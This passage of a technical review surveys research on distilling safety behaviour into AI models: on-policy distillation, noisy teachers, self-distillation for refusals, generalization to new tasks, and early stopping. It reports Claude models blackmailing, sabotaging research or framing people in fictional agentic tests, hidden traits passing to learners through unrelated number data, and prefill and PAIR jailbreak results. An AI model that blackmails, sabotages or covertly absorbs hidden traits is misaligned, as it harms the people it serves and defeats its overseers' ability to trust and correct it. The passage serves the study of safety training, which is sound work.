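Suppose the learner opens its answer to the wifi request with "Sure". The learner gave that word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, so the penalty is ln(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2. If the learner opens with "Sorry" instead, which it gave 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.9, the penalty is ln(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, so the update makes that opening more likely.

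The teacher can correct only what it would do differently. In one example, a learner treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. The same could happen when a learner begins a harmful answer with "Sure". If the teacher's own safety depends only on the first few tokens of a response, it will assign fairly high probability to the rest of the harmful answer and penalise it very little.

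In their main experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 reasoning examples, after which it solved 60% of AIME 2024 problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. They extrapolated that reaching 70% through more fine-tuning would have taken about two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The teacher for the second stage was Qwen3-8B, which has the same architecture as the learner, so the learner could represent the teacher's policy when all its parameters could change. However, the first-stage examples came from another model, so the two stages differ in teacher as well as method.

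Switching from supervised fine-tuning to on-policy distillation also narrowed a gap that looked like a limit of the policy class. After supervised fine-tuning, a learner with a rank-32 adapter was 13 points behind one with all its parameters trained, but after on-policy distillation it was 6 points behind. The adapter's rank was therefore not the only reason for the original gap.

Training a learner on its own text does not by itself prevent damage. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers it had written itself, its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each batch is a slightly unrepresentative sample, so the first updates change the model, and the fixed answers no longer match what it would write. On-policy distillation avoids this because the learner keeps writing new answers while the teacher stays fixed. This is consistent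 with the recovery of mathematics in the May experiments, where a few old answers moved a damaged learner back towards its earlier style.

Like GRPO, on-policy distillation cannot reward a kind of safe answer that the learner never writes. Thinking Machines Lab therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning, which can introduce text the learner does not already write. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that, for the method to succeed, the teacher and learner must reason in compatible ways and the teacher must offer abilities that the learner has not already encountered in training.

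The method also needs the teacher's probabilities, which commercial developers often withhold. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, worked around this by showing a copy of the learner a written demonstration and using that copy as the teacher. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% when shown a demonstration for each. The copy's policy also stayed closer to the original model (a KL divergence of 0.68) than did the policy of a learner fine-tuned on the same demonstrations (1.26). When a model learned three tasks in sequence, the new method preserved earlier skills that ordinary fine-tuning lost. A developer could use a stronger model's safety demonstrations this way if the learner can understand them.

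### Why an imperfect teacher changes the theory

The successes of on-policy distillation are puzzling because fixed demonstrations are enough for the bound from Foster and colleagues, which does not depend on the horizon. One possible explanation is that a learner that cannot represent its teacher can make errors that grow with the horizon, but on-policy distillation also helps when the two share an architecture. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that the teacher makes mistakes the learner should not copy.

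In their model, a clean policy π_* is mixed with errors at every step:

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi_*(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

The learner is trained only on demonstrations from a noisy teacher, π_η, which makes errors at rate η, drawn from a distribution ν. The goal is to match π_*, which is in the learner's policy class.

Suppose that π_* always acts the same way in a given situation. Even if the learner knows η and ν, the number of fixed demonstrations that guarantees a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε is, up to a constant,

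$$n_{\text{fixed}}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}}\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}$$

With no errors, the first factor is 1 and the bound, like the earlier one, does not depend on the horizon. With an error rate of 1%, the factor is about 24,000 for answers of 1,000 tokens and about 550 million for answers of 2,000 tokens. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method that learns from fixed demonstrations can avoid exponential growth.

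An error in an answer affects the tokens that follow. At an error rate of 1% per token, only about one answer in 23,000 reaches 1,000 tokens without a mistake. If early mistakes can't be corrected later in the answer, almost no demonstration shows the last steps of a correct answer.

A learner that writes its own text can ask for the teacher's choice at any point it reaches. Once it has learned the early steps, it can get to the later ones, and there the teacher is right 99% of the time. The number of answers on which the learner needs the teacher's feedback is then

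$$n_{\text{queried}}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^{2}}\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}$$

where α is an upper limit on the error rate and ρ is the highest probability that ν gives to any one token. If both are 0.01, the first factor is only 1.02, whatever the horizon, and the learner does not need to know η or ν. If the clean policy itself varies its answers, Sriraman and colleagues' general guarantee requires a number proportional to H², and the noise must be known. That is still polynomial instead of exponential.

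By the definitions used so far, this exponential requirement is a data limit, because fixed demonstrations contain too little information about the clean policy. But the developer can remove it by changing who writes the training text, without changing the teacher or the learner. The line between a shortage of data and a faulty training method is therefore less sharp here than in the three-part split of errors.

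The experiments support a variant of on-policy distillation more than the standard method. Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7 with written steps, using a teacher that had a 20% chance of error at each token and wrote nonsense after its first error. Supervised fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation both learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. The variant, in which the learner always writes its most probable next token during training, reached perfect accuracy. When the teacher made no errors, supervised fine-tuning learned fastest.

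Sampling tokens almost at random from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma teacher cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 60% to zero. A 270-million-parameter learner made progress with this noisy teacher only under one version of the variant. With the clean teacher, every on-policy method did much better than supervised fine-tuning.

For safety, the assumption about ν matters most. When the teacher's errors are spread thinly over many tokens, like typing mistakes, querying the teacher again reveals the right choice. The theorem does not help with consistent errors like those in Hara and Hino's model. If a teacher always helps with one type of fraud, querying it on the learner's own text would only teach the error more thoroughly.

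### A safety test with the same model as teacher

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an on-policy safety training method called OPSA. The teacher is a frozen copy of the learner with extra text in its prompt that encourages refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. The learner answers without the extra text, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's at every token. *SafeSteer* works similarly but alters the copy's activations instead of its prompt.

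The choice of text mattered. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate prompts and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. In a test of three prompts on three models, this rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and prompts with higher rates always produced less harmful learners.

The main comparison is with *ThinkSafe*, which uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model on answers it wrote in advance. Fu and colleagues also included SafeChain, whose answers come from a 70-billion-parameter model. All three methods used SafeChain's requests and trained every parameter. The safety score in the table is 100 minus the average of five percentages: the rates of harmful answers on three tests and of needless refusals on two.

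| Learner | Before | SafeChain | *ThinkSafe* | OPSA | OPSA's lead over *ThinkSafe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59.78 | 71.00 | 82.69 | 88.18 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.42 | 75.18 | 89.85 | 92.90 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.28 | 79.29 | 96.08 | 96.38 | 0.30 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 55.76 | 68.34 | 69.23 | 78.08 | 8.85 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 66.98 | 78.90 | 90.80 | 93.12 | 2.32 |

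The gains of 8.85 and 5.49 points are therefore only over *ThinkSafe*, on a score that combines harmful answers and needless refusals. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, about 3.3 of the 5.49 points come from fewer needless refusals. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 5.8 of the 8.85 points come from fewer harmful answers, though that model still gave harmful answers to 47% of requests on one test. OPSA also averaged 3 points more than *ThinkSafe* on reasoning and programming tests.

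These results are evidence against limited capacity as the explanation for the small *ThinkSafe* learners' scores. The same 1.5-billion-parameter network reached 78 with different training, so it could represent a better policy than the one that scored 69. The smallest models also gained the most, although they are the ones a hard capacity limit would be most expected to hold back.

These results are weaker evidence that on-policy text was the cause, because OPSA also differs from *ThinkSafe* in two other ways. It trains on the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled tokens, and it uses a carefully selected prompt. Zhao and Zhu's theory shows that full probabilities can help even when the text is fixed. To isolate the effect of who writes the text, Fu and colleagues would need to train on the same teacher's full probabilities over fixed answers.

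OPSA did best against attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate of these attacks fell from 14.3% with *ThinkSafe* to 3.6% with OPSA, and for two of the Qwen3 models it fell to zero. This is consistent with on-policy training, in which the learner gets feedback after its own bad openings. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting its request in response to the model's answers, OPSA did worse than *ThinkSafe* on three of the five models.

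### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When teacher and learner start as the same model, training can also find policies that the developer did not want. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described one such effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A teacher is told to love cats and then asked to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes anything that is not a number. A learner fine-tuned on 10,000 of these lists, without being told to love cats, may then name the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

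Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler case, in which training has changed the teacher's parameters slightly. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through a version of the calculation. Let teacher and learner both start at θ₀, and let one small training step move the teacher by Δ. The matrix J records how much each output on the unrelated data changes with each parameter, so the teacher's outputs differ from the learner's by about JΔ. If the learner takes one gradient step of size c to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

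$$\Delta_S=c\,J^\top J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_S=c\,\|J\Delta\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the learner never moves against the teacher's change. Suppose there are two parameters, the teacher moves by (3, 1) in some tiny unit, and the only output has J = (1, 2). The output changes by 5, the learner moves in the direction (5, 10), and the dot product of the two moves is 15 + 10 = 25. If the teacher had moved by (2, −1), the output would not have changed and the learner would have learned nothing.

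If the teacher's step reduced some loss, such as a measure of how little it likes cats, any small move with a positive component along Δ also reduces that loss, even if the data has nothing to do with cats. One step is enough for the theorem because the learner's first update already has the right sign. A learner with different starting parameters would have a different J, and its output would also differ from the teacher's for other reasons, so the product could have either sign.

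The theorem guarantees the direction in which the learner moves, but not that it will end up near the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee can fail once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting parameters. Stanton and colleagues had already found that giving a learner its teacher's initial parameters did not measurably change how well it matched the trained teacher, with 77% agreement either way. The theorem also does not strictly cover the teacher that loves cats, because an instruction changes that teacher's behaviour without changing its parameters.

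Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked what happens over many steps. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a learner, which began as a copy of the teacher's starting state, on images of random noise to match three spare teacher outputs that had played no part in the digit task. The learner recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. Its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. Removing that component from each update reduced accuracy to 10%, but the learner matched the spare outputs just as well.

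The two policies in the last result fit the teacher equally well, and no test on the training data would distinguish them. The training procedure alone determined whether the learner acquired the hidden ability.

In language models, how much of a teacher's preference the student picks up depends heavily on the method. Nief and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training, and afterwards in 9.1% with a rank-4 adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, transmission disappeared for the animals they tested. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing.

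*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports similar failures under full fine-tuning in three models. With adapters, Adam transmitted the trait reliably and plain gradient descent did not transmit it, although both reached a similarly low training loss. The optimiser can therefore determine which of several well-fitting policies a learner ends up with.

If a developer uses a copy of the learner as the safety teacher, the two models share a starting point, as the theorem requires, so removing visibly unsafe text may not remove every unwanted trait. Rewriting the data is a possible safeguard, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. Full fine-tuning may be another, but Nief and colleagues tested only harmless preferences, such as those for animals, trees and bands.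 They also could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

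## Whether demonstrated safety carries over to new tasks

A developer can demonstrate only some of the tasks that users will set, so a learner that matches its teacher on those may still be unsafe on others. Slutzky and colleagues cite several studies in which agents could carry out new tasks but no longer did so safely. They asked whether better training methods would fix this, or whether safety is inherently harder to extend to new tasks.

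### A safe teacher and an unsafe one

They trained learners on demonstrations from two kinds of teacher. The unsafe teacher pursues only the task. The safe teacher also avoids forbidden states, or acts so that a disturbance such as a gust of wind does little harm. They then measured how far each learner's actions were from its own teacher's, on trained tasks and on new ones. They compared actions rather than rewards because safety precautions can change how much reward is available.

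Their theory covers one of the simplest systems in control engineering:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t$$

Here x is the state, u the agent's action and w a disturbance, and the matrices A, B and D are fixed. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation from zero, and a fixed matrix R sets the penalty for acting. The best action is the state multiplied by a matrix K(Q), called the controller. The unsafe teacher's controller minimises the expected penalty, while the safe teacher's minimises the penalty under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

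The learner has to learn the map from task to controller. Slutzky and colleagues assume that its policy class contains both teachers' maps and that it has unlimited demonstrations of each training task, so it matches its teacher perfectly on all of them. Any remaining error must come from tasks that the demonstrations left out. How large it can be depends on how quickly the controller changes from one task to the next, which the Lipschitz constant measures:

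$$\text{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\ne Q_2}\frac{\|K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\|_F}{\|Q_1-Q_2\|_F}$$

This is the steepest slope of the map, where the distance between two matrices is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

A system whose state is a single number shows why safety can make the map steeper. Suppose a heater has to hold a room at a set temperature. A tenth of any deviation persists to the next step, the action changes the temperature one for one, and the penalty weight on acting is 1. Tasks differ only in q, the penalty weight on a deviation, which lies between 0 and 1. The controller corrects a fraction k of the current deviation.

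| Price of a deviation, q | Unsafe teacher's k | Safe teacher's k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The safe teacher corrects more because it prepares for a disturbance that keeps pushing in the same direction. Its k rises linearly until q reaches 0.09, where it cancels all of the persisting tenth. Beyond that point, k stays constant because a larger correction would overshoot. Its steepest slope is 1.11, about eleven times the unsafe teacher's 0.10.

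Suppose a learner matches its teacher exactly at q = 0, 0.5 and 1 and draws straight lines between those points. At q = 0.09, it corrects 0.018 of the deviation, while the safe teacher corrects 0.100, so the error is 0.082. With the unsafe teacher, the error is 0.002, about 36 times smaller. More demonstrations of the same three tasks would not change either error. Adding a training task at q = 0.09 would remove the error with the safe teacher entirely, because the safe map consists of two straight lines that meet there.

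### What the theorem guarantees

For systems with many dimensions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\left(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

The norm of a matrix is now the most it can stretch any vector. The factor α is at most 1, and it is largest when deviations persist longest in the direction where actions are penalized least and have the most effect. In the heater example, α is 1 and the coefficient is 1.67, so the bound is correct but far below the true ratio of 11.

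The coefficient can be arbitrarily large, but this is less dramatic than it sounds, because the coefficient grows as A shrinks and the unsafe map becomes flatter. The proof's lower bound on the steepness of the safe map, α³‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖, does not depend on A.

The coefficient can also fall below 1, and then the theorem does not show that the safe map is steeper. With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, the values in one of the simulations, this happens once ‖A‖ exceeds 0.243. The theorem also requires deviations to die away quickly and the matrices to be symmetric and to commute with one another. These may be limitations of the proof. In one dimension, the exact ratio is (1 + a)/a, where a is the fraction of a deviation that persists, so it is always above 2. In simulations with four and eight dimensions, the estimated ratio stayed above 1 even for systems that broke the theorem's conditions.

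A safe map with a steep slope somewhere can still be easy to learn for typical tasks. The heater's, for example, is flat for nine-tenths of its range. Slutzky and colleagues therefore also trained a network on 64,000 tasks to predict the controllers of a ten-dimensional system. On new tasks, the squared error, as a share of the controller's squared size, averaged 12.7% with the safe teacher and 0.14% with the unsafe one. On the training tasks, however, the network fitted the safe teacher better, with an error of 0.01% against 0.13% for the unsafe one.

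That is a large gap for a learner with 64,000 tasks and a nearly perfect fit. Some of it could still be an artefact, because an approximate numerical search produced the safe controllers, and the learner could not predict any irregularities in the search's results on new tasks. In a twenty-dimensional system, the learner no longer fit both teachers equally well. Its training error was 1.9% with the safe teacher and 0.5% with the unsafe one, so limited capacity or incomplete training may contribute to the gap there.

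### A drone and a customer database

Slutzky and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated quadcopter (a small four-rotor drone) that had to fly to a given position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes placed at random, and another withstood a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. The learners trained on flights to 30 targets, then had to reach 10 new ones.

The other experiment used a language model that operates customer-management software through a web browser. A task is a template, such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state. The two teachers were GPT-5.2 with and without seven safety rules in its prompt. For example, the rules required it to notify the user before saving personal data and to warn the user before entering a phone number that did not have ten digits. Each teacher carried out 30 tasks nine times with different details,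 producing 270 trajectories. The learner was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and small adapters. It trained on seven runs of each of 24 tasks, or 168 trajectories, without seeing the rules.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on new runs of trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.007% | 1.9% |
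| Customer software | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer software | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

For the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the learner's and teacher's actions, divided by the squared size of the teacher's actions. For the customer software, it is the share of the learner's actions that do not exactly match the teacher's.

Learners taught by safe teachers did about as well as the others on trained tasks but much worse on new ones. In the drone experiment, the likely cause is a data limit. The learner's input contained its position, its motion and its target but no map of the cubes, so the demonstrations might have contained no information about a cube on the way to a new target. The missing map cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the gap was even larger with the teacher that only had to withstand disturbances.

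The result for the language model is closer to real safety training but less conclusive. The model's actions include messages to the user, and a warning counts as an error if its wording differs even slightly from the teacher's. The safe teacher writes more warnings, so part of the nine-point rise may come from differences in wording rather than missing precautions. Neither experiment's error rate measures how often a learner hit a cube or saved personal data without notice. The language model learner was also far smaller than GPT-5.2, and only small adapters were trained, so a representational limit could matter on new tasks even though the adapters were enough for the trained ones.

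### More examples or more tasks

Developers often have a fixed budget for demonstrations. With 270 trajectories, they can show 30 tasks nine times each or 270 tasks once each. Extra runs of a task help the learner handle new names and phone numbers, but they don't show it what the teacher would do in a task that no demonstration covers. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that neither safe behaviour on new runs of trained tasks nor the ability to complete new tasks is evidence of safe behaviour on new tasks. They did not compare different ways of allocating the same budget.

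If the safe map is eleven times as steep everywhere, the training tasks have to be eleven times as close together to guarantee the same accuracy. That takes eleven times as many tasks if they differ in one respect, and 11³, or 1,331, times as many if they differ in three independent respects. A developer who knows where the teacher's behaviour changes can use far fewer tasks by choosing them there, as with the heater at q = 0.09.

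Slutzky and colleagues describe the difficulty as partly inherent in safety. It is still a data limit in the three-part split of errors, because adding the right tasks would remove it without changing the learner. More training on the same tasks would not remove it, and Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking instead for representations of tasks that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution. A written reason may be one such representation. For example, the sentence "correct q/0.9 of the deviation, but never more than a tenth" describes the heater's safe controller for every task.

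### Which training material carried over

Kutasov and colleagues compared training material for Claude models. In their tests, they placed the model in a fictional company and gave it a goal it could achieve unethically, by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically after different kinds of additional training.

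| Additional training | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in situations nearly the same as those in the test barely helped. The examples that worked best were much less like the test. In them, a user rather than the model faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools and only gives advice. The model trained on these examples also did best on a broader automated audit of its conduct, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of near-test scenarios.

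The quality of the answers mattered more than the type of scenario, and distance from the test was not an advantage in itself. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training on the advice without this rewriting gave a misconduct rate of 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

Training on material that demonstrated no answers also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, then gave it ordinary chat training. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests, documents produced better recall of facts about the constitution than the same content written as questions and answers. The improvement from documents also persisted through later reinforcement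 learning on harmlessness.

They attribute the original failure to gaps in the safety data. Nearly all of that data for Claude 4 was chat without tools, and they think that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its safety training was evidently tied in part to the name.

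All the comparisons in the table used the same network, so its capacity was not what kept the rate at 22%. The evidence suggests that the content of the training material was the cause. The reasons in that material may have taught the model principles it lacked or brought out a character it had already learned, so the result is consistent with both the data view and the selection view. The materials also differ in more than one way at a time, and all the tests are fictional scenarios.

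Demonstrations alone may determine little about the values a model applies to new tasks. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their values before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values in new situations, depending on which specification the documents described.

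These methods have not solved the problem at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios close to the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them. In situations unlike its training, however, it misbehaved far more often than later models. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

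### Refusal training that made models less safe

Safety demonstrations can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues distilled OpenAI's o1-mini into three open models and tested them on 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts.

| Learner | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
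| Qwen3, 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The change for Llama is too small to distinguish from chance, but the changes for the other two learners were consistent across several training runs. All three also lost 5 to 8 points on school mathematics.

A representational limit cannot explain why a learner gets worse. Zhang and colleagues trained only adapters, and an adapter with all its corrections at zero leaves the starting model unchanged. Gemma's policy class therefore included the starting model, which gave unsafe answers 5.0% of the time, but training moved away from it. The rate of unsafe answers also rose in larger models, by 6.8 percentage points for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and 8.4 percentage points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

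Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the demonstrations. A judge model classed a third of o1-mini's answers as borderline, meaning safe but close to harmful material, such as a careful discussion of a controversial event. Removing these answers reduced the damage and made two learners safer than they had been before training, which is good evidence of a fault in the data. But the learners still got worse at mathematics, which suggests that fine-tuning also did some general damage. The experiment compared the learners only with the same models before fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much safety they would have lost from the same amount of training on harmless text.

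The Llama model became slightly safer in Swahili and Javanese, which were missing from its training data, and less safe in some other languages, so the problem was not simply a failure to extend refusals to new languages.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three safety-trained learners of 2 to 3 billion parameters from larger models of the same families. The training text was all harmless, a standard set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. They varied the template, the fixed formatting around a request, using either plain text or a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. All the tests used the chat template. For each learner, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where training with the chat template reduced its safety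 most.

| Learner and test | Before | After training with plain text | After training with the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

The instructions, the teacher and the learner's capacity were the same in both conditions, so none of them can explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes behaviour most in the format used for training. If so, we would expect learners trained on plain text to improve less at following instructions, and they did. Narrow generalisation is usually a problem for safety training, but here it protected the safety that learners already had.

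The damage seems to depend on the teacher and learner both using the chat template, although Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of it to the learner's template. In their HarmBench results, the Llama learner's rate rose from 12.2% to 39.8% when both used the chat template, but was 13.4% when only the learner used it and 11.4% when only the teacher did. In those last two cases, the mismatch in format may have weakened what the learner picked up from its teacher. The damage did not require distillation, since ordinary fine-tuning with the chat template raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2%.

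### Habits of the base model

Deliberative alignment is meant to avoid shallow safety training, which changes only the first few tokens of an answer. Pathmanathan and Huang tested seven teachers and six learners and found that a large, capable teacher did not guarantee a safe learner, even when the two shared a base model.

When a learner failed on a harmful request, the researchers sampled eight more answers to it. In a significant fraction of cases, more than half of the eight were safe. In those cases the learner could represent a safe answer, and training had made one likely but not reliable, so neither limited capacity nor the absence of the behaviour explains the failures.

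Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe answers to the model the learner started from. The learner's token probabilities and internal states were closer to the starting model's on unsafe answers than on safe ones. To filter out unsafe answers, they had the learner write eight answers and kept the one whose internal state was least like the starting model's. On three sets of attacks, this filter cut the success rate by an average of 28%, 31% and 35%, whereas choosing one of the eight at random made almost no difference. It also lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%. The pattern remained after reinforcement learning, and the filter still cut successful attacks by 22% to 48%.

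This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' account, in which a model falls back on older behaviour where its safety training is thin, but the unsafe answers' similarity to the starting model does not prove that cause. The demonstrations taught the learners a new way of reasoning about safety rules, which presumably appears more often in safe answers. Safe answers would then look less like the starting model's, whatever caused the unsafe ones. The results also do not show whether more varied demonstrations or a better training method would remove the older behaviour.

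### Letting the learner stop

If a developer cannot demonstrate every task, the learner might at least stop when the demonstrations no longer show what to do. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) prove guarantees for this approach in *Learning When to Stop*. Their learner has full demonstrations from a training environment, but it sees only the situations the teacher encountered in the new environment, not the teacher's actions. For example, a self-driving car might learn from dashcam footage of a new city, which shows the road but not the steering.

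The learner must meet two requirements. It should rarely stop in the training environment, and before it stops in the new one, it should do only slightly worse than the teacher would. The first requirement rules out a learner that always stops, which would meet the second but be useless.

The basic method works as follows:

1. Keep every policy in the class that agrees with all the demonstrations, and choose one of them to act.
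2. Choose a small set of the others as validators, using the teacher's situations in the new environment.
3. Let the learner act as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

In the heater example, the demonstrations fit both the safe teacher's true map and a map that joins the three training tasks with straight lines. The two maps disagree at q = 0.09, so a learner with the true map among its validators would stop there instead of correcting too little.

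The number of validators does not have to grow with the policy class. Suppose 20 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool. Each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the challenger disagrees before all the validators at most one time in 21. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to turn this into a random choice of validators that works against every policy in the pool. If the policy class contains the teacher, so does the pool, and the learner stops no later than its first departure from the teacher on about 95% of the sampled runs.

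When the class does not contain the teacher, no policy may agree with all the demonstrations. The method then tolerates some disagreement and penalises it. Let Δ be the chance that the best available policy departs from the teacher at any point in a run, in whichever environment this is more likely. With suitable settings, both the rate of stopping in the training environment and the extra cost in the new one, as a share of the highest possible cost, are at most of order

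$$\Delta^{1/2}+\left(\frac{\log|\Pi|}{m}\right)^{1/5}+\left(\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

where m is the number of demonstrations, n is the number of runs without actions, and logarithmic factors are left out. More data shrinks the last two terms, but the first is a representational limit that data cannot reduce. The square root comes from a compromise, because extra validators catch more mistakes but also cause more needless stops. If Δ is 1%, ten validators and unlimited data give a bound of 21% on both quantities. If Δ is 0.01%, a hundred validators bring it down to 2%.

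The guarantee for a teacher outside the class applies to teachers and learners that always act the same way in a given situation. It requires the class to contain a policy that follows the teacher closely in both the old and new environments, and it does not limit how often the learner stops in the new one. Goel and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. In a small test of the general approach, they used a simpler method to choose three validators, trained a simulated lunar lander without wind, and then added wind. With a suitable threshold, the lander seldom handed over control in calm conditions and did so much more often in wind.

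Stopping must be safe, which is easier for a chat model than for a drone in flight. A small model that stops can pass the request to its teacher or to a person. If a whole answer counts as one action, the runs without actions are requests from new users, which a developer can collect without having the teacher answer them.
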